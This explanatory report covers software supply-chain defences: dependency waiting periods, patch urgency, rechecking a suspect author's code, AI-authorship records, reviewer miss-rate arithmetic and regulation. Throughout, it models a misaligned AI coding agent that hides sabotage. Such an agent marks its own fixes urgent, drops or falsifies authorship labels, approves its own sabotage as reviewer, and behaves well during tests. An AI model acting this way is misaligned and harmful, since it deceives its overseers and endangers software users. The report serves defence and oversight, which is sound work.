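Three days is much longer than defenders took to find many recent attacks. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes one from September 2025, in which an attacker tricked a maintainer into giving up login details and published harmful versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other npm packages, which together have more than two billion weekly downloads. The harmful versions were available for about two hours. Datadog Security Labs gives similar times for two other attacks. The axios attack was discovered after about three hours, and the packages in the s1ngularity attack were live for about four.

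In November 2025 the developer William Woodruff examined ten prominent attacks in a post that did much to popularise waiting periods. *on dependency cooldowns* (2025) quotes his finding that eight of the ten were stopped in less than a week. A 14-day wait would have avoided all but one of them.

The exception must be XZ Utils, which was among the ten and went unnoticed for 34 days. It is also the closest known parallel to sabotage by an AI coding agent. GitHub likewise says that its three-day wait does little against dormant backdoors, a compromised build system or sabotage by maintainers.

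These figures also leave out attacks that nobody has found yet, and some attacks last for years. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a package that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service. It was on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, and people downloaded it 37,100 times in that period. No practical waiting period would have helped against it.

### Does somebody else have to go first?

If everyone waits seven days to install an update, problems in it may not be discovered until the eighth. Paterson (2026), in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, adds the moral objection that people who wait are using those who don't as unpaid testers. He writes, "I don't want my security to depend on someone else getting hacked first."

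Woodruff answers that people who wait mostly rely on security companies (reported in Brockmeier, 2026, *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*). These companies scan new packages as soon as they appear and have a commercial reason to find harmful ones before their competitors do. Woodruff also thinks it unrealistic to expect everyone to wait, since some people will always want the newest version.

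The reply is convincing for crude attacks. A scanner can read a package or run it in isolation before any ordinary user installs it, and PyPI took less than an hour to remove the package that Claude Mythos 5 published, even though no ordinary user is known to have run it. But nobody has tested what would happen if nearly everyone waited. Some attacks may be discovered only because they affect a real victim, and these would presumably take longer to find.

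Scanners also have trouble with code whose purpose is unclear. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) points out that harmful and harmless packages use the same operating system functions, for example to send data over the network or start another program. A scanner therefore has to infer what the code is for. Sabotage that looks like an honest mistake, such as the photo program's skipped size check, may not use any of those functions. The package would then go unflagged during the week-long wait, which would only make people more confident in it.

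Paterson would prefer that package registries impose the wait. He proposes holding each new version in a queue for a few days so that scanners and volunteers can examine it before anyone else can install it. Debian already does something similar, with a minimum wait of two to ten days before a package enters its "testing" edition. A queue would protect people who have never heard of waiting periods and those who accidentally bypass their own settings when installing a single package by hand.

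A publishing queue would also give maintainers several days to notice and object to a release they hadn't planned, such as one submitted by a thief with a stolen password. npm's new approval step offers part of this protection for projects that turn it on, but it doesn't set aside time for outsiders to inspect the release. Woodruff agrees that queues would be better but thinks it would be hard to take instant publishing away from developers who are used to it.

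### What waiting costs

If an update fixes a security hole, delaying it leaves machines open to attack. Publishing the fix can increase the danger for machines that don't have it yet, because attackers compare the old and new versions to find the hole. Both customer waiting periods and slow rollouts have this problem. In a slow rollout, the first 10,000 machines get the fix while the rest are still exposed.

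Attackers often exploit flaws within a week of disclosure. The security company CrowdSec collects attack reports from 500,000 servers. Of 332 exploited flaws it tracked between late 2024 and mid-2026, 36% came under attack within a day of publication, 27% later in the first week, and 22% between the eighth and thirtieth days (CrowdSec, *What 500,000 servers saw*, 2026). Rapid7, another security company, found that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, 2026).

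The time can be even shorter if somebody publishes working attack code. Cerrudo (2026), in *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds*, reports that attackers used 91% of the exploited flaws with published attack code within 48 hours, and used one within 35 minutes.

The table sets CrowdSec's figures beside Woodruff's ten attacks. It shows why one waiting period can't suit every update.

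| Wait before installing | Package attacks avoided, out of Woodruff's ten | Exploited flaws already under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 8 | 63% |
| 14 days | 9 | Between 63% and 85% |
| 30 days | 9 | 85% |

However, the last column covers only flaws that attackers exploited at some point, and most flaws are never exploited. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, puts the number of newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 at about 1.4% of the number published. If CrowdSec's timing applies to these exploited flaws, attackers exploit fewer than 1% of published flaws within a week.

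In Garrity's data, from the security company VulnCheck, the median time from a flaw's publication to its known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. That is much longer than CrowdSec's figures suggest, probably because the two companies track different flaws and VulnCheck includes many old ones. About 200 flaws were exploited within a month of publication, roughly the same as in earlier half-years, although the number of published flaws had risen sharply. For 23% of exploited flaws, attacks had begun by the day of publication, so even a customer who installed the fix at once might have been too late.

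Most organisations already take much longer to patch than any recommended waiting period. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) gives a median of 87 days to fix flaws that attackers are known to use. For a company that takes this long, a three-day wait hardly matters, and shortening the other 84 days would help far more.

The number of fixes makes this harder. Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026) that Microsoft had fixed more flaws that month than in any earlier full year, and that the company credited language models for the volume. If attackers exploited 1.4% of them, that would be about 20 flaws. Attackers may well exploit a larger share of Microsoft's flaws than of most companies', but a customer would still have to pick a few dozen urgent fixes out of more than a thousand.

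AI finds more flaws that need quick fixes, and it probably also writes many of those fixes, which a company in a hurry will review less carefully. So far there is less evidence that attackers are using AI widely. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that Rapid7 saw AI in only 8% of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter of 2026.

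### Handling urgent and routine updates differently

The usual approach is to install urgent fixes quickly and delay other updates. Dependabot, for example, has a default three-day waiting period that doesn't apply to security fixes.

The US government adopted a more detailed version in June 2026. CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and let them put off lower-risk ones. The order sorts flaws by four criteria: whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet, whether attackers are known to be using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. CyberScoop reports that if a flaw meets all four, agencies must fix it within three days and check whether anyone has already broken in. Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* lists the slower deadlines as 14 days, 60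 days and the next system upgrade.

The order binds only federal agencies, but the four questions are useful to anyone. A company might install a fix on its public web servers the same day and give its internal machines a week. That would leave the internal machines exposed for longer but keep a bad update from reaching every machine at once.

A software producer can make the same distinction in its rollouts. CISA, FBI and ACSC advise producers to consider how fast an urgent security fix should go out compared with routine changes, and warn customers that staying a version behind to avoid new bugs can leave known holes open. An urgent fix can still go through stages, only faster. Giving it to 10,000 machines an hour before everyone else would catch a fault like CrowdStrike's and delay the fix by only an hour for the rest. Shipping the fix without that month's new features also helps, because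 the diff is then short enough for a reviewer to read closely, and the features can follow later.

Attackers can also use any fast route to avoid the wait. Readers who commented on Brockmeier's article pointed out that a dishonest maintainer, or a thief with a maintainer's password, could mark an update as urgent. One reader suggested accepting only urgent updates that come with a public security notice. Another replied that anyone can get such a notice issued, and the first answered that an attacker would probably not want the attention.

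The same problem arises if a company lets one AI agent find a flaw, write the fix and decide that the fix is urgent. The agent would then choose how much scrutiny its own code gets, and a misaligned one could send a sabotaged change down the fast route. Before using the fast route, the company could have a person or another developer's model confirm that the flaw exists and that the fix closes it. This is much faster than a full review, but it doesn't show that the fix does nothing else, so somebody should still read an urgent change in full within a few days of its release.

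## Withdrawing an update and rechecking its author's other code

Some harmful updates will reach users despite these checks. The first steps in responding are the same whoever wrote the code, but the last step, rechecking the author's other code, is a far bigger task when the author is an AI model.

### Stopping the damage

If the company behind the photo program learns that its latest version contains the sabotaged fix, it should first stop delivery by taking that version off its download servers and asking app stores to remove it. This is quick and does little harm if the alarm is false.

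The company then returns users' machines to a safe version. Updaters often refuse to install older versions, because an attacker could use one to bring back known security holes. The company may therefore have to release the old code again under a higher version number. Debian did this after the XZ Utils backdoor, with a package numbered "5.6.1+really5.4.5". But Jia Tan, who had released the backdoored version, had also released 5.4.5, so nobody could be sure it was safe without rechecking Jia Tan's earlier work.

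The third step is to replace every password and key that the harmful code could have reached. The company should wait until the affected machines are clean, because code that is still running can steal the replacements too. The exception is keys that can publish further updates, which the company should cancel at once. After that, the company looks for other harm from the same source.

Going back to the old version doesn't undo what the new one has done. Reinstalling the previous cPGuard, for example, would not have recovered the stolen passwords and might not have removed the backdoor. Some machines can't receive the old version, such as the computers that CrowdStrike's update crashed, which took days to recover. If harmful code ran with administrator rights, it could have changed anything on the machine, including the tools used to look for it, so the safest course is to erase the machine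 and reinstall everything.

### The credential that Grafana Labs missed

Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, was one of the companies affected by the TanStack attack. On 11 May 2026, its build machines ran harmful code that leaked credentials. The company replaced the leaked credentials it had found and believed it had found them all, but it had missed one, according to Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026).

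An attacker first used the missed credential on 14 May, 60 hours after the theft, and then copied all of Grafana Labs' code repositories. The company found out on 16 May, after the attacker had published a ransom demand, and refused to pay.

The second clean-up was much broader. The first had covered only the credentials that the company's data showed were affected, so it could have missed others. This time the company suspended all of its GitHub applications and replaced every credential the attacker could have reached, finishing about 30 hours after it confirmed the break-in. It also stopped all non-critical code changes for about eight days while engineers looked for tampering. They scanned 1,200 repositories and carried out 2,300 pull request reviews in one critical repository.

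Grafana Labs says the attacker did not alter its codebase, but its own timeline lists malicious changes that it found and reverted. Mandiant, the security company that audited the incident, found no evidence of tampering in public repositories or in those that produce software for users. This narrower finding is consistent with both the company's statement and its timeline.

### The University of Minnesota patches

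Grafana Labs was searching for an intruder's changes, but in 2021 the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, had to recheck the work of contributors they had trusted. Researchers at the University of Minnesota had sent the project deliberately flawed patches to test its review process. On 21 April, the senior developer Greg Kroah-Hartman called for everything the group had submitted to be removed and reviewed again, and proposed reverting 190 patches as a start.

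The researchers replied that those 190 patches were unrelated to the study and, as far as they could tell, correct (Phoronix, *University of Minnesota Linux "Hypocrite Commit" Researchers Publish Open Letter*). The kernel's Technical Advisory Board published the results of a full recheck on 5 May. The breakdown in Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* adds up to 435 changes.

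| Result of the recheck | Changes |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and in need of fixing | 39 |
| Already fixed by a later change | 25 |
| No longer relevant | 12 |
| Made before the research group existed | 9 |
| Removed at the author's request | 1 |

More than 80 developers helped with the review and fixes, according to TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*, and Kroah-Hartman eventually reverted 37 patches. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reports that none of the deliberately flawed code had reached the main kernel. So the 39 changes that needed fixing, 9% of the total, were apparently honest mistakes.

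Finding all of one author's work for a recheck is also hard. The study's five patches came from two accounts under false identities, according to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. A search for university email addresses would have missed them. The Linux Foundation, which supports the kernel project, had to ask the researchers for a complete list. The board's review also missed a visiting student who had used a private address, according to the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021). The project had not accepted any of that student's four patches.

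### When the suspect is a model

If investigators confirmed that one version of an AI model had sabotaged a change, every project with code from that version would have reason to doubt that code. There could be thousands of these projects, many of them private, and most of the code would carry the names of the people who ran the model.

The kernel developers could ask the Minnesota researchers what they had done. Asking an AI model is less useful, because it usually doesn't remember its earlier sessions and might give a false answer if it is misaligned. The model's developer may have records, such as the 481 million that Anthropic searched after the PyPI case, but it may not have kept the relevant ones or be able to tell which code ended up in a release.

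Removing all of the model's code is rarely an option. The kernel could have worked without 190 patches, but a company whose AI writes 80% of its code would have no working program left. It would have to keep using the suspect code while people rechecked it.

Before rechecking the model's other code, the company should find out whether the first flaw was sabotage. If 9% of the changes by honest researchers needed fixing, a model's work will contain plenty of ordinary mistakes too. It can help to give the same version of the model the same task many times, then vary the details. If the flaw keeps appearing for one kind of customer and hardly ever for others, as with DeepSeek-R1 and Tibet, investigators know where to look first. If it never reappears, they have learned less, because the model may behave differently in a test.

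### How the work grows

Nobody seems to have published how many hours the Minnesota recheck took, or what share of the kernel's code each AI model writes. A rough estimate for one widely used model therefore needs several assumptions:

- AI helped with 90% of kernel changes. This borrows a guess by Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics code, that about 90% of contributors use language models.
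- The suspect model accounts for a third of all AI-assisted changes.
- The kernel has five releases a year, each with 18,533 changes. That is the count for Linux 7.3 in Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), which was a record, so the yearly total may be a little high.
- Rechecking a change takes half an hour, and one person works 1,800 hours a year.

The table's last row applies the same one-third share and half hour to the 110 million pull requests that GitHub says coding agents have opened.

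| Code to recheck | Changes | Hours | Years of work for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Minnesota patches | 435 | 218 | 0.1 |
| One model's changes in one kernel release | 5,560 | 2,780 | 1.5 |
| One model's changes in a year of kernel releases | 27,800 | 13,900 | 7.7 |
| One model's pull requests on GitHub | 37 million | 18 million | 10,000 |

Doubling the model's share of changes or the time per change doubles the hours. Half an hour is probably too little to recheck a subtle change. Another reason the GitHub figure is an upper limit is that it includes abandoned proposals and hobby projects that nobody needs to recheck.

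The pace of the kernel recheck gives a second estimate that doesn't depend on the half hour. About 80 developers, most of them presumably busy with other work, rechecked 435 changes in two weeks. At that rate, 27,800 changes would take them almost two and a half years, and new code would keep arriving.

AI could do much of the first pass. At the average price of Anthropic's Code Review, checking 27,800 changes would cost roughly $420,000 to $700,000, which is affordable for a project as important as Linux. Posch (2026) reports in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that kernel developers already run several leading models on each new patch. The reviewing model should come from a different developer than the suspect model. People should still read the most sensitive code, along with any change that no person had reviewed before.

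If people carefully recheck a random sample of 1,000 of the 27,800 changes and find no sabotage, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all the changes contain sabotage of a kind they would recognise. That still allows for up to about 83 sabotaged changes, and one may be enough to do serious damage.

### The kernel's AI label

All of these estimates assume that investigators can tell which changes the model wrote. For part of 2026, the kernel project collected that information through its "Assisted-by" lines, which named the model and its version. In a July message to other developers, Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled that the lines were meant to help the project find the changes a model had helped write if a court ruled against that model over copyright or if it turned out to be prone to certain security flaws. Corbet wouldn't guess whether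 the lines would ever prove useful.

Other developers disliked the rule. Christian Brauner objected that naming models gave AI companies free advertising and added little useful information. Theodore Ts'o pointed out that some contributors might be using unreleased models whose names weren't public, and Kroah-Hartman knew of companies that refused to let the name appear. Corbet (2026) circulated Brauner's proposal to shorten the label to "Assisted-by: LLM" in the patch *coding-assistants*, and the project adopted it. Reviewers could still see from the label that AI had been involved, but it no longer helped anyone find a particular model's work.

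In October the kernel's leading maintainers agreed to drop the label altogether, mainly because most people ignored it. Only 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in Linux 7.3 carried one. If AI helped with 90% of the changes, a search for the label would have found about one in nine of the AI-assisted ones. Some contributors didn't know about the rule and others feared a backlash, Linux Stans reports. At least one maintainer removed the labels before accepting patches. Kroah-Hartman had argued in July for keeping the label as a signal to reviewers, but Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) says he later supported removing it.

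Maintainers still want to know how contributors made a patch, but suggested putting this in the cover letter (the message that introduces a set of changes) instead of the permanent change history. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a hostile blog post, complains that nobody will be able to tell easily whether AI wrote a serious defect. For rechecking, that criticism is fair. Investigators could search old messages for cover letters, but this would be slow and would miss everyone who didn't mention AI.

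The maintainers also had good reason to drop a rule they couldn't enforce. One participant in the July discussion noted that contributors can deny having used AI, and nobody can prove otherwise. Incomplete labels can mislead investigators into treating unlabelled code as safe. A misaligned agent that labels its own code could omit the label or name a different model.

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* requires a person to review all AI-written code, sign off on it and take full responsibility for it. An investigator can therefore find out from the sign-off who vouched for a change, but not which model wrote it.

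### Records that would make a recheck possible

A company has more control over its own tools than the kernel project has over its volunteers, so it can record AI use automatically. Each entry should give the exact version of the model, the lines it wrote, the person who ran it and the task they gave it. It should also name whoever approved the change, including the version of any AI reviewer, because a fault in the reviewer would also cast doubt on everything it had approved. The account records in SLSA's source track include only part of this information.

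Recording who wrote each line matters because people often edit a model's code before they submit it. Later changes also move and reformat lines, so the tool that shows who last touched a line may name someone who only changed its spacing. The company therefore needs to keep each original change as well as the current code. It also needs a list of the changes in each release so that it knows which customers to warn.

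The hosting service or another separate system should write these records, and the coding agent shouldn't be able to edit them. The company should keep them for as long as anyone uses the software. Records deleted after a year would not help with a flaw like Heartbleed, which nobody reported for two years.

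## Judging a whole pipeline, with a worked example

A customer usually can't read a vendor's code or watch its developers, so to judge the vendor's pipeline, the customer has to find out which checks the vendor runs and how much each one catches. The table shows how the main checks apply to the three places where harmful code can enter.

| Check | What it can detect at the source | In the build | During delivery |
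|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | Harm that the reviewer recognises in the diff | Harmful build instructions, if they are in the diff | Nothing |
| AI reviewer | The same, plus effects in other files if it can open them | Harmful build instructions, if they are in the diff | Nothing |
| Automated tests | Behaviour that breaks a test | The same, if the tests run on the finished file | Nothing |
| Static analysis | Known dangerous patterns | Nothing | Nothing |
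| Provenance | Missing approvals, if the record covers them | The wrong source or build system | A file from another build system |
| Reproducible build | Nothing | Code that isn't in the source | A replaced file, if rebuilders check what users receive |
| Code signing | Nothing | Nothing | A file that someone altered after signing |
| Public release log | Nothing | Nothing | A file that the vendor never listed |
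| Staged rollout | Visible harm on the early machines | Visible harm on the early machines | Nothing, if the attacker skips the stages |
| Customer's waiting period | Harm that somebody reports in time | Harm that somebody reports in time | Harm that somebody reports in time |

Most of the build and delivery checks compare two things, such as hashes. An assessor can therefore learn a lot by confirming that each check exists, covers every release and blocks any release that fails it. Some checks are easy to test. For example, an assessor can change one character of an update on a test machine and see whether the updater refuses to install it.

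Most checks at the source depend on a person or program recognising harm. An assessor therefore needs to know whether a vendor reviews its code and what share of harmful changes the reviewers catch, though few vendors could provide that second figure.

For every check, it's also worth asking who can switch it off, and whether the vendor's coding agent is one of them.

### An invented vendor

Suppose a newspaper is deciding whether to install the photo program on its staff's computers. The program's maker tells the newspaper how its pipeline works. The company is invented, and all the numbers about it here are assumptions:

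- An AI coding agent writes most of the changes.
- An AI reviewer reads every change and misses 50% of the sabotaged ones.
- Human reviewers miss 70% of the sabotaged changes they read.
- Two teams build each release separately, and the company signs it only if the results match. The updater refuses files without a valid signature.
- New versions go out in stages over a week.

The 70% is within the range found in experiments on human reviewers, who missed 35% to 97% of planted flaws when nobody had mentioned security. The 50% is at the pessimistic end of the published tests of AI reviewers.

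This company is well protected during build and delivery. An attacker who had the signing key or got into both build systems could still succeed, so the newspaper should ask who has access to the key and to those systems.

None of this would stop the sabotaged crash fix, because it is in the official source and would cause no visible trouble during the rollout. The newspaper therefore depends almost entirely on the two kinds of reviewer to catch this kind of change.

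### What two reviewers miss together

Suppose the AI reviewer and the human reviewers all read the same 100 sabotaged changes. The AI misses 50 of them. If the humans' misses are independent of the AI's, the humans also miss 70% of those 50, and 35 changes get past everyone (0.5 × 0.7 = 35%).

The two miss rates don't show whether the misses are independent. The people catch 30 of the 100 changes, and the result depends on which 30:

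- At best, all 30 are among the 50 that the AI missed. Only 20 changes then get past everyone.
- At worst, the AI has already caught all 30. All 50 of the AI's misses then get through, and human review has added nothing.

If one reviewer misses a share *h* of sabotaged changes and the other misses a share *a*, the share that both miss is at most the smaller of *h* and *a*, and at least *h* + *a* − 1, or zero if that is negative. In this example, the upper limit is 50% and the lower limit is 20%.

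The true figure is likely to be above 35%, because some changes are harder for everyone. Suppose half of the sabotaged changes are easy to spot and half are hard, with these miss rates:

| Sabotaged changes | Missed by people | Missed by the AI reviewer | Missed by both, if independent within the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Hard half | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| All | 70% | 50% | 41% |

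The averages are still 70% and 50%, but 41% of the changes now get past everyone. If the AI caught every easy change and both reviewers missed every hard one, the figure would reach the upper limit of 50%. A saboteur would presumably prefer hard changes, which would also raise the figure. It would rise too if the human reviewer read the AI's approval first and then checked less carefully.

In the planted-flaw test by Yang and colleagues, the AI reviewers missed the same flaws far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. A person and an AI probably have less in common than two AIs do, but nobody seems to have measured how much human and AI misses overlap on sabotaged code.

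To get below 35%, people would have to be especially good at finding what the AI misses. A company can encourage this by giving them a different job from the AI's. If its AI reviewer is weak on effects outside the changed files, for instance, people could concentrate on those.

### When most changes skip human review

So far, people have read every change. If they instead read a random 20% while the AI reviewer still reads everything, 35% of the sabotaged changes that people read get through, assuming misses are independent. Half of the sabotaged changes that only the AI reviewer reads also get through. Overall, 0.2 × 35% + 0.8 × 50% = 47% get through, only three percentage points fewer than with the AI reviewer alone.

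The overall share would fall to about 38% if the AI missed 40% instead of 50%, but only to 44% if the people missed 40% instead of 70%. This alone doesn't justify dropping human review and spending the money on a better AI reviewer.

But these calculations assume that the AI reviewer is trying to find sabotage. If the same misaligned model writes and reviews the code, it might approve every sabotaged change.

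| Share of changes that people read | Sabotage that gets through if the AI reviewer works as assumed | If the AI reviewer approves all sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| All | 35% | 70% |
| 20% | 47% | 94% |
| None | 50% | 100% |

Human review therefore serves partly to protect against a bad AI reviewer, and a company gets little of that protection if people read only a fifth of its changes. Using a reviewer from a different AI developer would make the case in the last column less likely.

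Choosing which changes people read can work better than picking them at random, as assumed here. If the company sends its most sensitive code to people, and 60% of sabotaged changes are in that code, the overall share falls from 47% to 41%. But if the coding agent can influence which changes count as low-risk, it could keep people from reading any of its sabotage. The newspaper should ask who decides which changes are low-risk.

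A model that sabotages more than once is likely to have some successes and some failures. If it makes three sabotaged changes, and each independently has a 47% chance of getting through, there is about an 85% chance that at least one reaches users and about a 90% chance that a reviewer catches at least one. The company's response to the first catch therefore matters a great deal. The other sabotaged changes will stay in the program if the company fixes only the one it caught, but it has a chance to find them if it rechecks the model's other work.

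Whether 47% is acceptable depends on how much damage the program could do. The newspaper might accept it for a photo program that can open only pictures, but reject it for a program that runs with administrator rights on every computer. The newspaper can also reduce the possible damage by limiting what the program can access.

### Measuring detection with planted faults

The company can measure its miss rates rather than guess them, using a method that Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed in the early 1970s. Developers call it fault seeding or error seeding. Someone plants known faults in a program, other people look for faults without knowing where they are, and the share of planted faults they find is an estimate of their detection rate.

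Mills wanted to estimate how many ordinary bugs remained. If testers find 20 of 40 planted bugs and also 10 ordinary ones, they are probably finding about half of all the bugs, so there were about 20 ordinary bugs and about 10 remain. This works only if the planted and ordinary bugs are equally easy to find.

To measure how well review catches faults, the company could put harmless faults into some proposed changes and send them through its normal process. A separate system should block those changes from being merged, whatever the reviewers decide. Somebody in charge should approve the exercise in advance, which the University of Minnesota researchers did not arrange with the Linux kernel project. The company should include ordinary changes too and count the false alarms, because a reviewer that rejects everything would find every fault.

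Suppose the reviewers find 20 of 40 planted faults. The estimated detection rate is 50%, but chance could have made it too high or too low. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 40), or about 7.9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so it runs from about 35% to 65%. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many faults. Even if the reviewers found all 40 faults, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 7%.

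The company should also count the faults that its AI and human reviewers both miss, because that gives the combined miss rate without assuming that their misses are independent. Forty faults are too few for this. If both missed 14 of the 40, the interval would run from about 20% to 50%, which is no narrower than the range the newspaper could already work out from the two miss rates. With 400 faults and the same share missed, it would run from about 30% to 40%. Few companies would want to write 400 faults by hand, but AI could do most of the writing, as it did for Yang and colleagues.

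Real sabotage is probably harder to find than planted faults. People who plant faults tend to copy well-known types, which human reviewers may recognise and AI reviewers may have seen in training. Planted faults also tend to fit inside one change, which makes them easy to confirm, while real sabotage could depend on code elsewhere. Reviewers who know that a test is under way probably also look harder, as people did when Braz and colleagues asked them to look for security problems.

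A misaligned AI reviewer might also recognise the test and behave well during it. The measured detection rate is therefore probably an upper limit on the rate for real sabotage. A poor score is more informative than a good one, since reviewers who miss half of the planted faults are unlikely to do better against an author who is trying to get past them.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

A vendor that sells software in the European Union has to follow the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for hardware and software products. The act entered into force on 10 December 2024 and applies in stages. The European Union's *Article 71 Entry into force and application* (2024) sets three dates:

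- The rules on the outside bodies that assess products have applied since 11 June 2026.
- The duty to report certain security problems has applied since 11 September 2026.
- Everything else applies from 11 December 2027.

The act will require manufacturers to assess a product's security risks, test and review its security regularly, list its components and distribute updates securely. They will also have to provide security fixes separately from new features where technically feasible. Manufacturers can assess most products themselves, but some that are especially important for security may need an outside assessment before they go on sale, as Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel* explains. Products that comply will carry the CE mark.

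The European Commission published more than 80 pages of non-binding guidance on the act in July 2026. According to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), outside assessors and national authorities will probably still use it to interpret the rules consistently.

The requirements apply to the product, whoever or whatever wrote its code. The act has rules for products that are themselves high-risk AI systems, but it doesn't address an AI author that might sabotage the product. It also doesn't set a minimum detection rate for review or require a person to read each change. An assessor could still use the mandatory risk assessment to ask whether the manufacturer considered its coding agent as a possible source of harm.

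The reporting duty could expose some sabotage. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) says that manufacturers must report actively exploited flaws and severe incidents, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Severe incidents include some in which harmful code gets into a product. But a company that finds the missing size check, takes it for an honest mistake and sees no sign that anyone has exploited it probably doesn't have to report it.

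### The US Secure Software Development Framework

The main US guidance is the Secure Software Development Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It is voluntary for private companies, though a customer can require it in a contract. The final version, 1.1, dates from February 2022. NIST published a draft of version 1.2 in December 2025 and planned to finish it by the end of March 2026, but its page for the framework still listed 1.1 as the final version in April.

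*Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly every check in the table. The draft's practices include protecting code from tampering, letting customers verify releases, and keeping records of where components came from. A new practice on updates includes staged rollouts and a way to return to an earlier version. Reproducible builds appear only as an example of how to carry out a task, and the examples are optional.

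The draft is much less strict about review. It lets each organisation decide whether people, tools or both should examine its code, and it lists having experts look for backdoors as another optional example. The photo program's maker could therefore follow the framework even if people read only a fifth of its changes, or none. NIST says it doesn't intend the framework as a checklist, so a customer learns little about which checks a vendor runs from its statement that it "follows the SSDF".

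The draft asks organisations to protect their development systems from internal as well as external threats. Internal threats could include a coding agent, but the draft never mentions AI. NIST's 2024 supplement on AI covers developing AI models securely and doesn't deal with sabotage in the code those models write for others.

NIST comes closer in separate guidance, released for comment in 2026, that demonstrates the framework. It says that people should validate what AI generates and give AI-assisted work a level of review comparable to that for human changes. It also lists signed malicious code as a risk. But its stated concern about AI-written code is that the code may be insecure or not work, and NIST doesn't discuss a model that hides harm on purpose. Comparable review would also be a weak safeguard against such a model, because people miss many planted flaws in other people's code.

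NIST is also working on ways to give AI agents their own identities and trace their actions to accountable people, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Explores AI's Role in DevSecOps*. That would make it easier to find other changes made by a suspect model.

In *What NIST should know when updating the SSDF for AI*, Luis Villa argues that the framework itself should change, because it assumes that companies can train their developers and that people can review the amount of code produced. Villa works for Sonar, which sells code-checking tools. Villa would make review and testing mandatory for AI-written code and require tools that give the same answer every time, which an AI reviewer may not do. Mandatory review would close a gap in the draft, but a consistent tool can still miss the same flaw every time, as CodeQL's results suggest. Villa is mainly worried about unreliable models and outsiders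 who manipulate them, so even this proposal doesn't directly address a misaligned AI author.

For now, a customer concerned about AI sabotage has to ask about it separately. The draft framework recommends putting security requirements into contracts and having suppliers attest that they meet them. The newspaper could use such a contract to require that people read every change to the code that opens pictures or installs updates, that the coding agent can't alter the checks, and that the company shares the results of its planted-fault tests each year.
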